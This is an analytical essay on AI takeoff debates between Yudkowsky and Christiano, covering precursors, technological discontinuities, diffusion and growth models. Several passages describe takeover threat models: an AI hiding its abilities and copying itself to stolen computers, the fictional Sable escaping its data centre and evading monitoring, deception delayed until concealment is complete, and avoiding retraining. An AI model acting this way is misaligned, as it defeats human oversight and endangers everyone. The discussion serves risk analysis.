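Yudkowsky sketched one way the gap could close unseen. A laboratory such as DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. The laboratory then applies the next version of that AI to itself, which makes the AI substantially better at designing AI. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing power, and its abilities become much more general. It realises that it should hide them, sets up a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and keeps improving on stolen computers until it is superintelligent. A weaker system precedes each stronger one, as Christiano predicts, but no customer has used any of them. Yudkowsky stressed that this was just a counterexample and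 that his view did not depend on it.

The owners of a weaker system might also choose not to use it. If their AI could design nanotechnology that was impressive but not powerful enough to protect the world from other people's AI, they would have a reason to wait, because revealing it would attract unwelcome attention.

Christiano argues that a rival would build a slightly weaker military AI first and use it to take the leader's assets. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes everyone can control the most powerful AI they can build. If controlling these systems is hard, a rival might own one for months without daring to run it at full strength. Christiano's intermediate stage would then be much less profitable, even if the intermediate systems existed.

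### Prototypes far ahead of products

Yudkowsky expects the dangerous AI to be a research prototype, built by people who are trying to create general AI. Turning a prototype into a product takes a long time, so he thinks the best prototypes will be much more advanced than anything on sale. In his example, a company has technology that could power a true self-driving car. Regulators would take a few years to approve the car, and the same technology ends the world before they do.

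The prototype might also come from a neglected part of the field. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky says no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was trying to build a similar system. He concludes that a trillion dollars of AI investment would not rule out a surprise if most of it went to other parts of the field.

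He connects this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", facts that somebody could discover but that few people know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano assumes that the route to general AI will contain no valuable secrets, because everyone will know which research pays and will already be funding it. Yudkowsky has written fiction about such a society, dath ilan, where people build vaccine factories before a pandemic because somebody has calculated that they will be profitable. He pointed out that our own society did not do this before Covid-19.

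These examples show that a small project can overtake a large field, but not how often it happens. Yudkowsky himself wonders whether historians pay more attention to cases where somebody left the popular path because those cases are more interesting. He also accepts that the first general AI might come from an approach that has already made people rich, but he refuses to treat that as the default.

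### An economy that resists small improvements

Yudkowsky thinks regulation and institutional inertia, more than a shortage of clever ideas, limit what AI can do for growth. Only an AI clever enough to get around them would transform the economy quickly, and he thinks such an AI would already be dangerous. The obstacles therefore delay a boom and also raise the ability an AI needs to start one, bringing it closer to the ability needed to act decisively.

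Yudkowsky's prediction needs both a short gap and slow adoption, because with only one, the boom could still start first. A surprising prototype lets the decisive act come early, but other companies' AI could already have started a boom by then.

### What the model allows

In calling it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come first, Yudkowsky meant that there were several reasons to expect this and that any one of them might be enough. He set out what he thought a defender of the doubling had to believe:

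- Five years before general AI, somebody builds a different kind of AI that is general enough to transform the economy but not to improve itself or do AI research.
- Businesses everywhere adopt it within a year, despite all the rules that require them to work in particular ways.
- World output doubles over the next four years, and nobody builds anything more general in the meantime.

Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI this would be, and why nobody would build the full version during those five years. His questions are fair, but he has described only one way the doubling could happen. Christiano expects a series of products, each somewhat better than the last, so his view doesn't require a single system that appears five years early and then stays the same. Businesses could start adopting the early products while developers were still working on later ones. AI could also help with AI research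 for years before it could take over that research completely.

Yudkowsky suggested that a group might use an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. That could double world output in four years, and general AI might take that long to arrive. He did not think the doubling would help, because he still expected everyone to die afterwards.

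His model also allows for AI to become a very large business. In 2021 he said that AI companions might be a $100 billion industry within ten years, and that he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a pretty big deal by then without being generally intelligent. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so such an industry would be about 0.1% of it. He accepted that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automated AI research could raise world output by a similar amount, but even $500 billion would add only about 0.5%.

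Yudkowsky thought the year of 10% growth that Christiano predicted would be "genuinely hard" to achieve without mass persuasion by AI, and he didn't want to count a rebound from a pandemic. But he said such a year was possible under his model. General AI might be slow to arrive while narrower systems had enough uses across the economy to produce 10% growth. If that happened and AI was clearly the cause, he would say that Christiano's prediction seemed to be coming true.

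Max H's "maybe" therefore fairly summarizes Yudkowsky's view of a single boom year. But it understates Yudkowsky's doubt about the four-year doubling, which he could imagine but clearly did not expect.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that any group that builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. The middle part of the book is a story about how this could happen.

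In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, works better when it runs on more computers, and does most of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of English. Galvanic sets it to think for 16 hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its training and escape from its data centre, and it takes over the world within months.

The story relies on secrecy, not on an economic boom. Galvanic's safeguards don't detect what Sable is thinking, and most people don't know that a takeover has begun. Sable appears in the near future, when competing AI companies have strong reasons to adopt any technique that improves their models. After it escapes, the takeover lasts months, which is too short for a four-year doubling of economic output, so any such doubling would have to have happened before Sable existed.

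Sable also takes over without an intelligence explosion. In *More Was Possible*, a LessWrong post about a review of the book, Vaniver (2025) points out that Sable considers improving itself but decides to wait, because it doesn't yet know how to make sure that a smarter version would share its goals. In the book's online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario from among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. So they don't regard a takeover lasting months as especially fast.

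*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* considers an alternative story in which everyone is much more careful and a much smarter AI escapes much later. It says that this story is less realistic and that the delay would not change the final outcome. But the delay could change the order of the two takeoffs, because the economy would have longer to accelerate before the escape.

The supplement also has a page called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which answers "Probably." But another passage of the supplement, which a reader quoted in reply to Vaniver, says that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to the argument. The argument assumes only that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter mainly because people might have little time left to react. This position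 is closer to "maybe" than Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast, though the supplement is defending a claim about extinction and leaves the order of events mostly open.

### Does the story need a sudden jump?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier says she thinks the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff that the book never defends. She argues that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one chance to make AI safe. She points out that AI progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a "village idiot" and those of Einstein, but she says it has spent plenty of time there. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he did not think his arguments depended on fast takeoff.

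Max Harms, a novelist and MIRI researcher, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until well after people have lost control. He also argues that continuous progress can be fast, and that learning from weaker AIs doesn't give anyone a second chance with the first AI able to take over. He compares that AI to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers might know a great deal about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it.

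Collier replied that she had been wrong to say the book required an intelligence explosion, but that it still needed a radical break between Sable and earlier systems. Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape in a single night, and safeguards that worked on earlier models fail. Another participant in the discussion answered that Sable's improvements come from three plausible technical advances, and that real models have changed about as much from one generation to the next. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that earlier AIs had already thought about avoiding retraining. A third participant thought Collier still had a point, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring at the same time.

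Harms is right that the story works without an intelligence explosion, and Collier is right that it contains a sudden change in what an AI can get away with. But neither point settles which takeoff comes first. Even if scaling laws are predictable, a series of steadily improving models could produce something like Sable before the economy had grown much, if the models improved quickly and businesses adopted them slowly.

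Collier's doubts about biology matter more here. Biologists told her that an AI would need many rounds of slow experiments to do the bioengineering in the story, however intelligent it was. If they are right, preparation would take longer, p would be larger, and the economy would have more time to respond before the decisive act.

### What the two men agree on

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the physical world eventually, and neither thinks people will remain in control by default. Christiano accepts the central thesis of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

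Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about how a takeoff would end. In 2013 he wrote that a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. By April 2022, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he was saying that humanity would not solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, or even try very hard. He said this in a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

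Yudkowsky could imagine dangerous AI emerging during an investment rush, from technology that was already earning a lot of money, and he thought everybody would still die. He summarised Christiano's story as one in which "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly".

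## Do slightly weaker AI systems have slightly smaller effects?

Smooth growth produces Christiano's order only if AI takes years to get from being able to drive a boom to being able to act decisively. The length of this gap, g, depends on the usefulness of precursors, which are AI systems somewhat weaker than the first one able to act decisively. If a precursor with 90% of the ability can do roughly 90% of the useful work, people will be making money from powerful AI long before any AI can act decisively. If precursors are almost useless until they cross some threshold, g could be a few weeks, and nobody would have time to build a business on them.

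In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this largely through historical cases, and they often read the same case in opposite ways.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology but less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

Christiano replies that evolution was not optimizing for usefulness, whereas AI companies will be. He adds a point about probability. Suppose that intelligence is an ordinary technology, and that evolution would still have had a 50% chance of producing a sudden leap, because it was selecting for something else. Then the leap can at most double the odds that intelligence is special. Somebody who started at one to four would end at one to two. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is his: the more plausible the innocent explanation was beforehand,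 the less the leap can prove.)

Yudkowsky answers that the case still shows what designs are possible. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it selected human ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. The resulting brain could also build nuclear power plants, though no gene was selected for that. He concludes that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must add many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

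He accepts that AI may take a different path. Developers train current systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. In 2021 he thought this produced a "weirdly shallow" generality. He saw GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many games, as less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee but able to do a much wider range of tasks than an animal at a comparable stage.

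The human case is good evidence that a short gap is possible, but weaker evidence about how long the gap will be. This is partly because people had modern brains for a very long time before they had much effect on the planet. They first had to accumulate language, farming, writing and science. An AI would start with all of that already written down, so it might skip the delay. That argument relies on a difference between AI and humans, so the human case doesn't support it.

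### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The earlier pile was a precursor in every technical sense, but it was no use as a source of power.

In a pile, each generation of neutrons splits atoms and so releases the next generation. The multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. Yudkowsky used it to answer Christiano's point about AI that is mediocre at self-improvement: there is a huge gap in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, the arithmetic is:

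| Generations | Neutrons at 0.999 | Neutrons at 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | less than 1 | 22 million |

A difference of 0.2% in the factor eventually separates a dead pile from an explosion, but after 100 generations the two piles still look much alike. Generations in a pile last a small fraction of a second, so the physicists did not have to wait long. If an AI took a month for each round of improvements, 1,000 rounds would take 83 years. An AI that barely crosses the threshold will therefore take off fast only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon rises well above 1.

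Christiano expects the crossover to come while rounds of improvement are still slow. He called the models in which AI suddenly passes such a threshold "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them.

The pile also gave plenty of warning to anyone measuring its neutrons. When the factor k is below 1, each neutron that enters the pile leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team tracked the neutron count as they added layers, and worked out in advance which layer would make the pile critical. The rising count had no effect on the electricity supply, so someone watching only that would have had no warning. The pile therefore supports Christiano's view that precursors exist and improve steadily, but also Yudkowsky's view that they don't have to be useful.

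### The Wright Flyer

There was no long period in which people could only partly fly. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but Yudkowsky notes that these were not machines that flew 80% slower.

The economic history of flight was much less sudden. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), early planes travelled only hundreds of feet. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But planes kept getting faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to centuries of progress at the old rate.

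So the steady gains in speed were hidden until range passed a threshold. Similarly, an AI model might get better at a job for years while it was still too unreliable for anyone to use, and then become reliable enough. This pattern doesn't support either man's view over the other's, because a hidden build-up could end in a sudden boom as easily as in a sudden catastrophe.

### How often technologies jump

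Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so it helps to count across many of them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length, explosives and chess programs.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it put the technology. In their example, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any sensible continuation of the earlier trend.

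| Finding | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| Events that caused large and robust jumps | 10 |

The ten events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a ceramic superconductor and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that was about five times as heavy as any before it and lost money for years. Several had little to do with what most people wanted from the technology. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about 1 mile, but it was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city.

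Christiano predicts smooth progress in whatever people are trying hard to improve, and this pattern gives him some support. The researchers separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures close to its main purpose, such as the cotton that one person can gin in a day. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each. The six trends in performance had an average of 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. However, six trends are not many, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

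Nuclear weapons are the most awkward case for Christiano. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. Yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so a graph of cost might have shown nothing unusual. Nuclear weapons became decisive in war without first making anyone rich. Christiano replied, in the comments on the 2021 exchange, that there are excellent physical reasons why nuclear weapons were an exception, and that nobody has given comparable reasons for AI.

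### The selection problem

AI Impacts (2019) looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and says it followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. It treats its figures as a loose upper limit, so they don't show that a third of all technologies jump.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a big discontinuity, and Sempere guessed that about a third of those, or 4 in 50, would pass the stricter AI Impacts test. Sempere made these judgments quickly, mostly from Wikipedia articles. A reader also objected that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it can easily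 include one discontinuity even if discontinuities are rare.

After allowing for what was known about AI, Sempere put the chance that AI was the kind of technology that would have a large and robust jump at about 30%, and the yearly chance of the jump, if it was, at perhaps 2%. Together, these figures imply only about a 2% chance of such a jump in any particular four-year period. The order of the takeoffs depends on a jump at the right time, and a jump in 2012 or 2016 could have happened without shortening g.

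But the minimum jump these studies count is much too large for this purpose. A large jump is a century of progress, and AI Impacts did not count anything below ten years. If g would otherwise be two years, a two-year jump is enough to remove it. The study found no jump of ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none when AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. But the best chess program was about four years ahead of trend in 2008, and AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Jumps of that size could decide which takeoff comes first.

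### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

AlphaGo was probably a leap of this intermediate size. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a later conversation, Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump, and asked him what he thought the graph for chess engines looked like. Chess engines did improve smoothly, and serious programmers had worked on chess for much longer than on Go.

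They disagree in a similar way about AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky says the first AlphaFold could not yet replace older methods, while the second shocked researchers who had already been shocked once. He thinks most of its parts had precedents, but only DeepMind knew how to put so many of them together. Christiano did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small.

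That answer defends his claim about money, since a leap in something few people pay for is not a leap in economic value, but it is a weaker defense of his order of events. Protein design could be one of the few skills a decisive act requires, and a sudden gain in it could shorten g even if AI's total revenue grew smoothly.

Yudkowsky suggested that a system might go from not working to working when somebody adds a single missing piece, such as a better training technique. Christiano replies that he expects this to happen constantly to individual projects, but not to the best system in the field, because the leading developers have already found the easy improvements.

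### The argument over GPT-3

GPT-3 is the clearest example of how careful people can disagree about whether an AI system's capabilities jumped. OpenAI released the language model in May 2020. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, describes it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* as 117 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text, but it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

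Branwen and Matthew Barnett argued about it in the comments on the 2021 exchange. Barnett posted a graph of how well successive language models predicted the words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress. He suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people largely because OpenAI marketed it well, though he later withdrew the word "marketing".

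Branwen replied that the marketing had consisted of publishing a paper, and that the graph was evidence on the wrong question. In 2018, nobody could have told from the prediction error which abilities would appear at which level. The graph doesn't show how low the error must fall before a model can hack its way onto the internet or support a billion-dollar company. Branwen thinks the overall curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus.

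Barnett answered that researchers do study how prediction error relates to particular skills. He cited a Google paper in which human ratings of a chatbot's answers rose almost in a straight line as the chatbot's prediction error fell. He allowed that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might appear abruptly, but expected these to be harder to find. He also found it suspicious that the supposedly smooth quantity was easier to measure than the supposedly abrupt one. Christiano thought many apparent spikes in ability came from how people measured it.

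Simple arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and that one mistake ruins it. (This is an illustration, not a model of GPT-3, and it assumes that mistakes are independent.)

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of task finished half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

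The error rate falls steadily, while the system goes from almost never completing the whole task to nearly always completing it. A researcher who gives credit for each correct step will see no jump. But for some tasks, partial success is useless. A break-in that fails at step 90 gets the attacker nothing and may alert the victim. Yudkowsky makes the same point about deception, arguing that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait until it can conceal everything before it acts.

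Many jobs tolerate more errors, because a person can check the work and correct mistakes. This supports Christiano's view, since businesses can profit from a system that fails one time in five, while an attacker may need one that almost never fails. For this reason, g could be longer than the abrupt jumps in scores suggest.

Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who helped lead its development, and that this view seemed close to Christiano's. But he agreed with Branwen about forecasting. He wrote that we could use smooth curves to predict when each important ability would appear if we had watched several other planets develop AI, whereas we have watched only our own, which is still developing it.

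### Longer tasks and better hackers

Since then, researchers have tried to measure progress in units closer to real work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model succeeded at in half its attempts. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend held across several generations of models and was regular enough to look like the gradual progress Christiano expected. At that rate, a model released two years after another could handle tasks about 11 times as long.

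The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 its developer, Anthropic, gave the model only to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Suppose, for illustration, that this leap put the model seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.

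Seven months is small compared with the jumps in the AI Impacts study, and is about one doubling on the task-length trend. A leap of that size would not be enough to produce Yudkowsky's order if g was going to be six years. In the earlier example, where g is 6, p is 2 and d is 3, the decisive act would move from year 8 to about the middle of year 7, and the four-year doubling would still finish first, five months ahead instead of a year. But if the two takeoffs were already going to be within seven months of each other, one such leap could reverse their order, and several leaps in the same direction would add up.

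The type of skill that leapt matters as well as the size of the leap, because exploiting software flaws is more obviously useful for seizing computers than for running a hospital or a factory. If dangerous skills often develop ahead of AI's general usefulness, g will be shorter than we would estimate from an overall index of ability. A single case can't show that they do. The gap in public access was also brief, since in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

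General usefulness doesn't necessarily rise in step with test scores either. Two models could score the same on an index of benchmark results, yet on a company's real tasks one might do 60% of what a good employee would do and the other 80%. The second would be worth a good deal more to an employer.

This possibility makes it hard to infer g from a graph of benchmark scores, and it leaves open whether the gap is long or short. A model that does 80% of a job well may still be worth paying for, and Christiano expects AI to become useful in this way. But if employers mostly need the last 20%, AI could remain close to transforming the economy for several more generations of models, while those models kept getting better at the narrower skills that a decisive act requires.

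## How quickly the economy takes up powerful AI

An AI that can do most of an accountant's work affects the economy only once businesses use it. If they take ten years to adopt it, a decisive act could happen during those years, before the economy changes much. If they take six months, a boom could come first even when the gap between the two kinds of AI is short. Christiano thinks this delay, the diffusion lag d, depends mostly on how good the AI is, while Yudkowsky thinks it depends mostly on laws and institutions, which don't speed up when AI improves.

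### Houses, vaccines and factories

Christiano expects AI to become quicker to deploy as it becomes more powerful. This is plausible for much office work, because a system as capable as a good new employee could read the manual and ask colleagues what to do. A less capable system needs engineers to fit it into each company's procedures.

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build houses. They forbid both, so he expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before general AI, but many barriers to trade and to hiring foreigners have nothing to do with language. He also pointed out that once rich countries had most of the Covid-19 vaccines they needed, they did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

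Christiano replied that at least some governments would allow new factories. Yudkowsky doubted this, saying that the whole developed world rejects open borders and that its regulators all make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

How governments treat housing and migration is probably a poor guide to how they will treat robot factories, though. Voters notice little of what their town loses by blocking new houses, but a government that blocks robot factories may fall behind a rival country in wealth and weapons. Christiano's argument requires growth to accelerate in only some countries, so it is enough if some governments respond to that pressure.

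Christiano's criterion requires world output to double in four years. Suppose the countries that welcome AI produce a fifth of world output and the rest keep growing at 3% a year. The welcoming countries would then have to grow by about 53% a year to meet the criterion. If they produced half of world output, they would need to grow by about 30% a year. So a few willing countries could start a boom that everyone notices, but they would struggle to meet the criterion unless one of them was very large.

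Christiano also questioned Yudkowsky's example of the self-driving car that waits years for approval. He thought that self-driving cars would probably be on the roads already, so the question was whether the company could send its improvements to those cars. This is a good point, and it applies to any AI that customers reach over the internet, because even if the first version takes years to gain acceptance, the next may replace it in a week.

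Christiano added that wide adoption doesn't have to involve many people if a few giant companies make up a large part of the economy. An AI company that can't persuade manufacturers to change their methods might open its own factory, though it would still need land, permits and electricity.

### When new AI spreads faster than old AI

Christiano's claim that intermediate AI takes an intermediate time to spread sounds as if it guarantees a gradual boom. It doesn't, because the time could fall so quickly that newer systems overtake older ones. The following figures are invented:

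| AI first exists in | Time to spread, falling slowly | In wide use by | Time to spread, falling quickly | In wide use by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | 10 years | year 10 | 10 years | year 10 |
| Year 2 | 9 years | year 11 | 7 years | year 9 |
| Year 4 | 8 years | year 12 | 4 years | year 8 |
| Year 6 | 7 years | year 13 | 1 year | year 7 |

When the time a new system takes to spread falls slowly, the economy adopts each system in turn and growth rises in steps. When that time falls by more than a year each year, the newest system comes into wide use first and the economy skips the older ones. Capability and ease of adoption have both improved steadily, but most of the economic effect arrives at once in year 7. Forum writers call this a "sonic boom", because the sound of an aircraft flying faster than sound reaches a listener all at once.

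Davidson gives a reason to expect something like this in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Automating a fifth of a job is awkward, because the tasks depend on one another and the person doing them keeps the whole context in mind. Companies normally solve this by reorganising the work, which typically takes decades. If AI that can do 20% of tasks is followed within a few years by AI that can do all of them, most companies won't have time to reorganise around the earlier version and will go straight to the AI that can do the whole job.

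This supports Yudkowsky's view more than Christiano's. Powerful AI could spread as fast as Christiano says without weaker AI first producing the gentler boom he expects.

Christiano replied, in a later conversation with the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, and he gave examples. Companies could therefore deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. If he is right, even an AI that stays current for only a year could noticeably affect growth.

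### Why one slow task holds back the rest

Even if every government and company welcomed AI, output might rise much less than AI's abilities suggest. Suppose that making some product takes 50 hours of desk work and 50 hours of physical work, and that AI speeds up only the desk work:

| Desk work becomes | Hours per product | Output per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no faster | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 55 | 1.82 |
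| 100 times as fast | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times as fast | 50.005 | just under 2 |

Going from desk work that is 10 times as fast to desk work that is 10,000 times as fast is an extraordinary advance in AI, but it raises output by only about 10%. Once desk work is 100 times as fast, doing the physical part 10% faster saves 4.5 hours on each product, while any further improvement in desk work saves at most half an hour.

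Economists call tasks of this kind weak links. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to a brittle rubber seal. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies it to computing. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrices the computer should invert, however quickly it inverts them.

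In a talk of the same name that May, Jones estimated that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is only about 2% of its output. He also brought up radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

How much a weak link matters depends on how easily other tasks can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of one can fully replace another. Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, that those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, and that the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − s), raised to the power σ / (1 − σ):

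| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Share needed to double output | 94% | 80% | 29% |

Researchers have used values across this range. Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, which he put at half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published his article. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2, though Jones usually works with about 0.3. Davidson's model, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, has a bottleneck setting equivalent to about 0.67, but in that model the setting matters mostly for AI research. To double output, AI would have to take over four-fifths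 of the economy if σ is 0.3, but less than a third if it is 0.67.

The table leaves out the further gains from people moving from tasks that become free to tasks that still need them, as the workers in the 50-hour example did. A laid-off programmer can't become an electrician overnight, but over ten years many people could retrain, or younger people could choose different careers.

The weak links that matter for the order of the two takeoffs are the tasks AI can't yet do. If those tasks are physical, an economic boom has to wait for robots, and by the time robots are common, an AI could also use them to act on the physical world.

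### Reorganisation, and what output leaves out

New technology often costs a business money before it earns any. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign its procedures around AI. Its output falls by 10% in both years, then settles at 30% above where it started. The firm's measured productivity would fall during the redesign even though the AI was useful from the first day. If a better model came out every two years and each one needed a fresh redesign, the firm might never reach the 30% gain.

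Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years, counting from 2005, when several completed a desert race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

World output also leaves out some of what AI does. When a product gets cheaper very fast, people spend little on it even if they use it a lot. The computer industry's share of US output, for example, has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s. Yudkowsky made the related point that competition among companies selling similar coding assistants may keep their revenue far below the value of the work the assistants do. Output would also miss most of the benefit if AI-aided medicine gave people several more decades of healthy life, which Conversable Economist thinks could matter more than the extra growth.

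This could hide an AI that had become extremely capable in research or persuasion while the economy grew by 3% as usual, but not a four-year doubling of the economy, which would show up in measures ranging from electricity use to freight.

### What the growth models find

Davidson's three-year takeoff measures only what AI could do. In the same 2023 work, he expected about ten years between businesses using AI for 20% of tasks and using it for more than 95%, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intend. Besides the usual delays, he thought that workers and organisations would resist being replaced, and that people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to a trustworthy AI. His model does not simulate this delay, so the ten years are his own judgement.

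Davidson also sees reasons why uptake might be faster. A laboratory might keep its best AI for its own research until it has a superhuman system, then release that system all at once. The system might be good at persuading regulators, by honest means, to let it cure diseases. If the AI is not aligned, he expects its effects to arrive faster than its abilities improve, because an AI that decides to take control won't wait for permission. Regulation therefore lengthens d but does much less to delay a decisive act.

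In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much automation has contributed to past growth. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a step they call "heroic". They found that the gains from automation come mainly from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened.

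They then simulated the future in two ways, with σ set to 0.3:

- If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant rate of growth.
- If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

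These figures are from a March 2026 draft. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, which is still well below the 19% a year needed to double the economy in four years.

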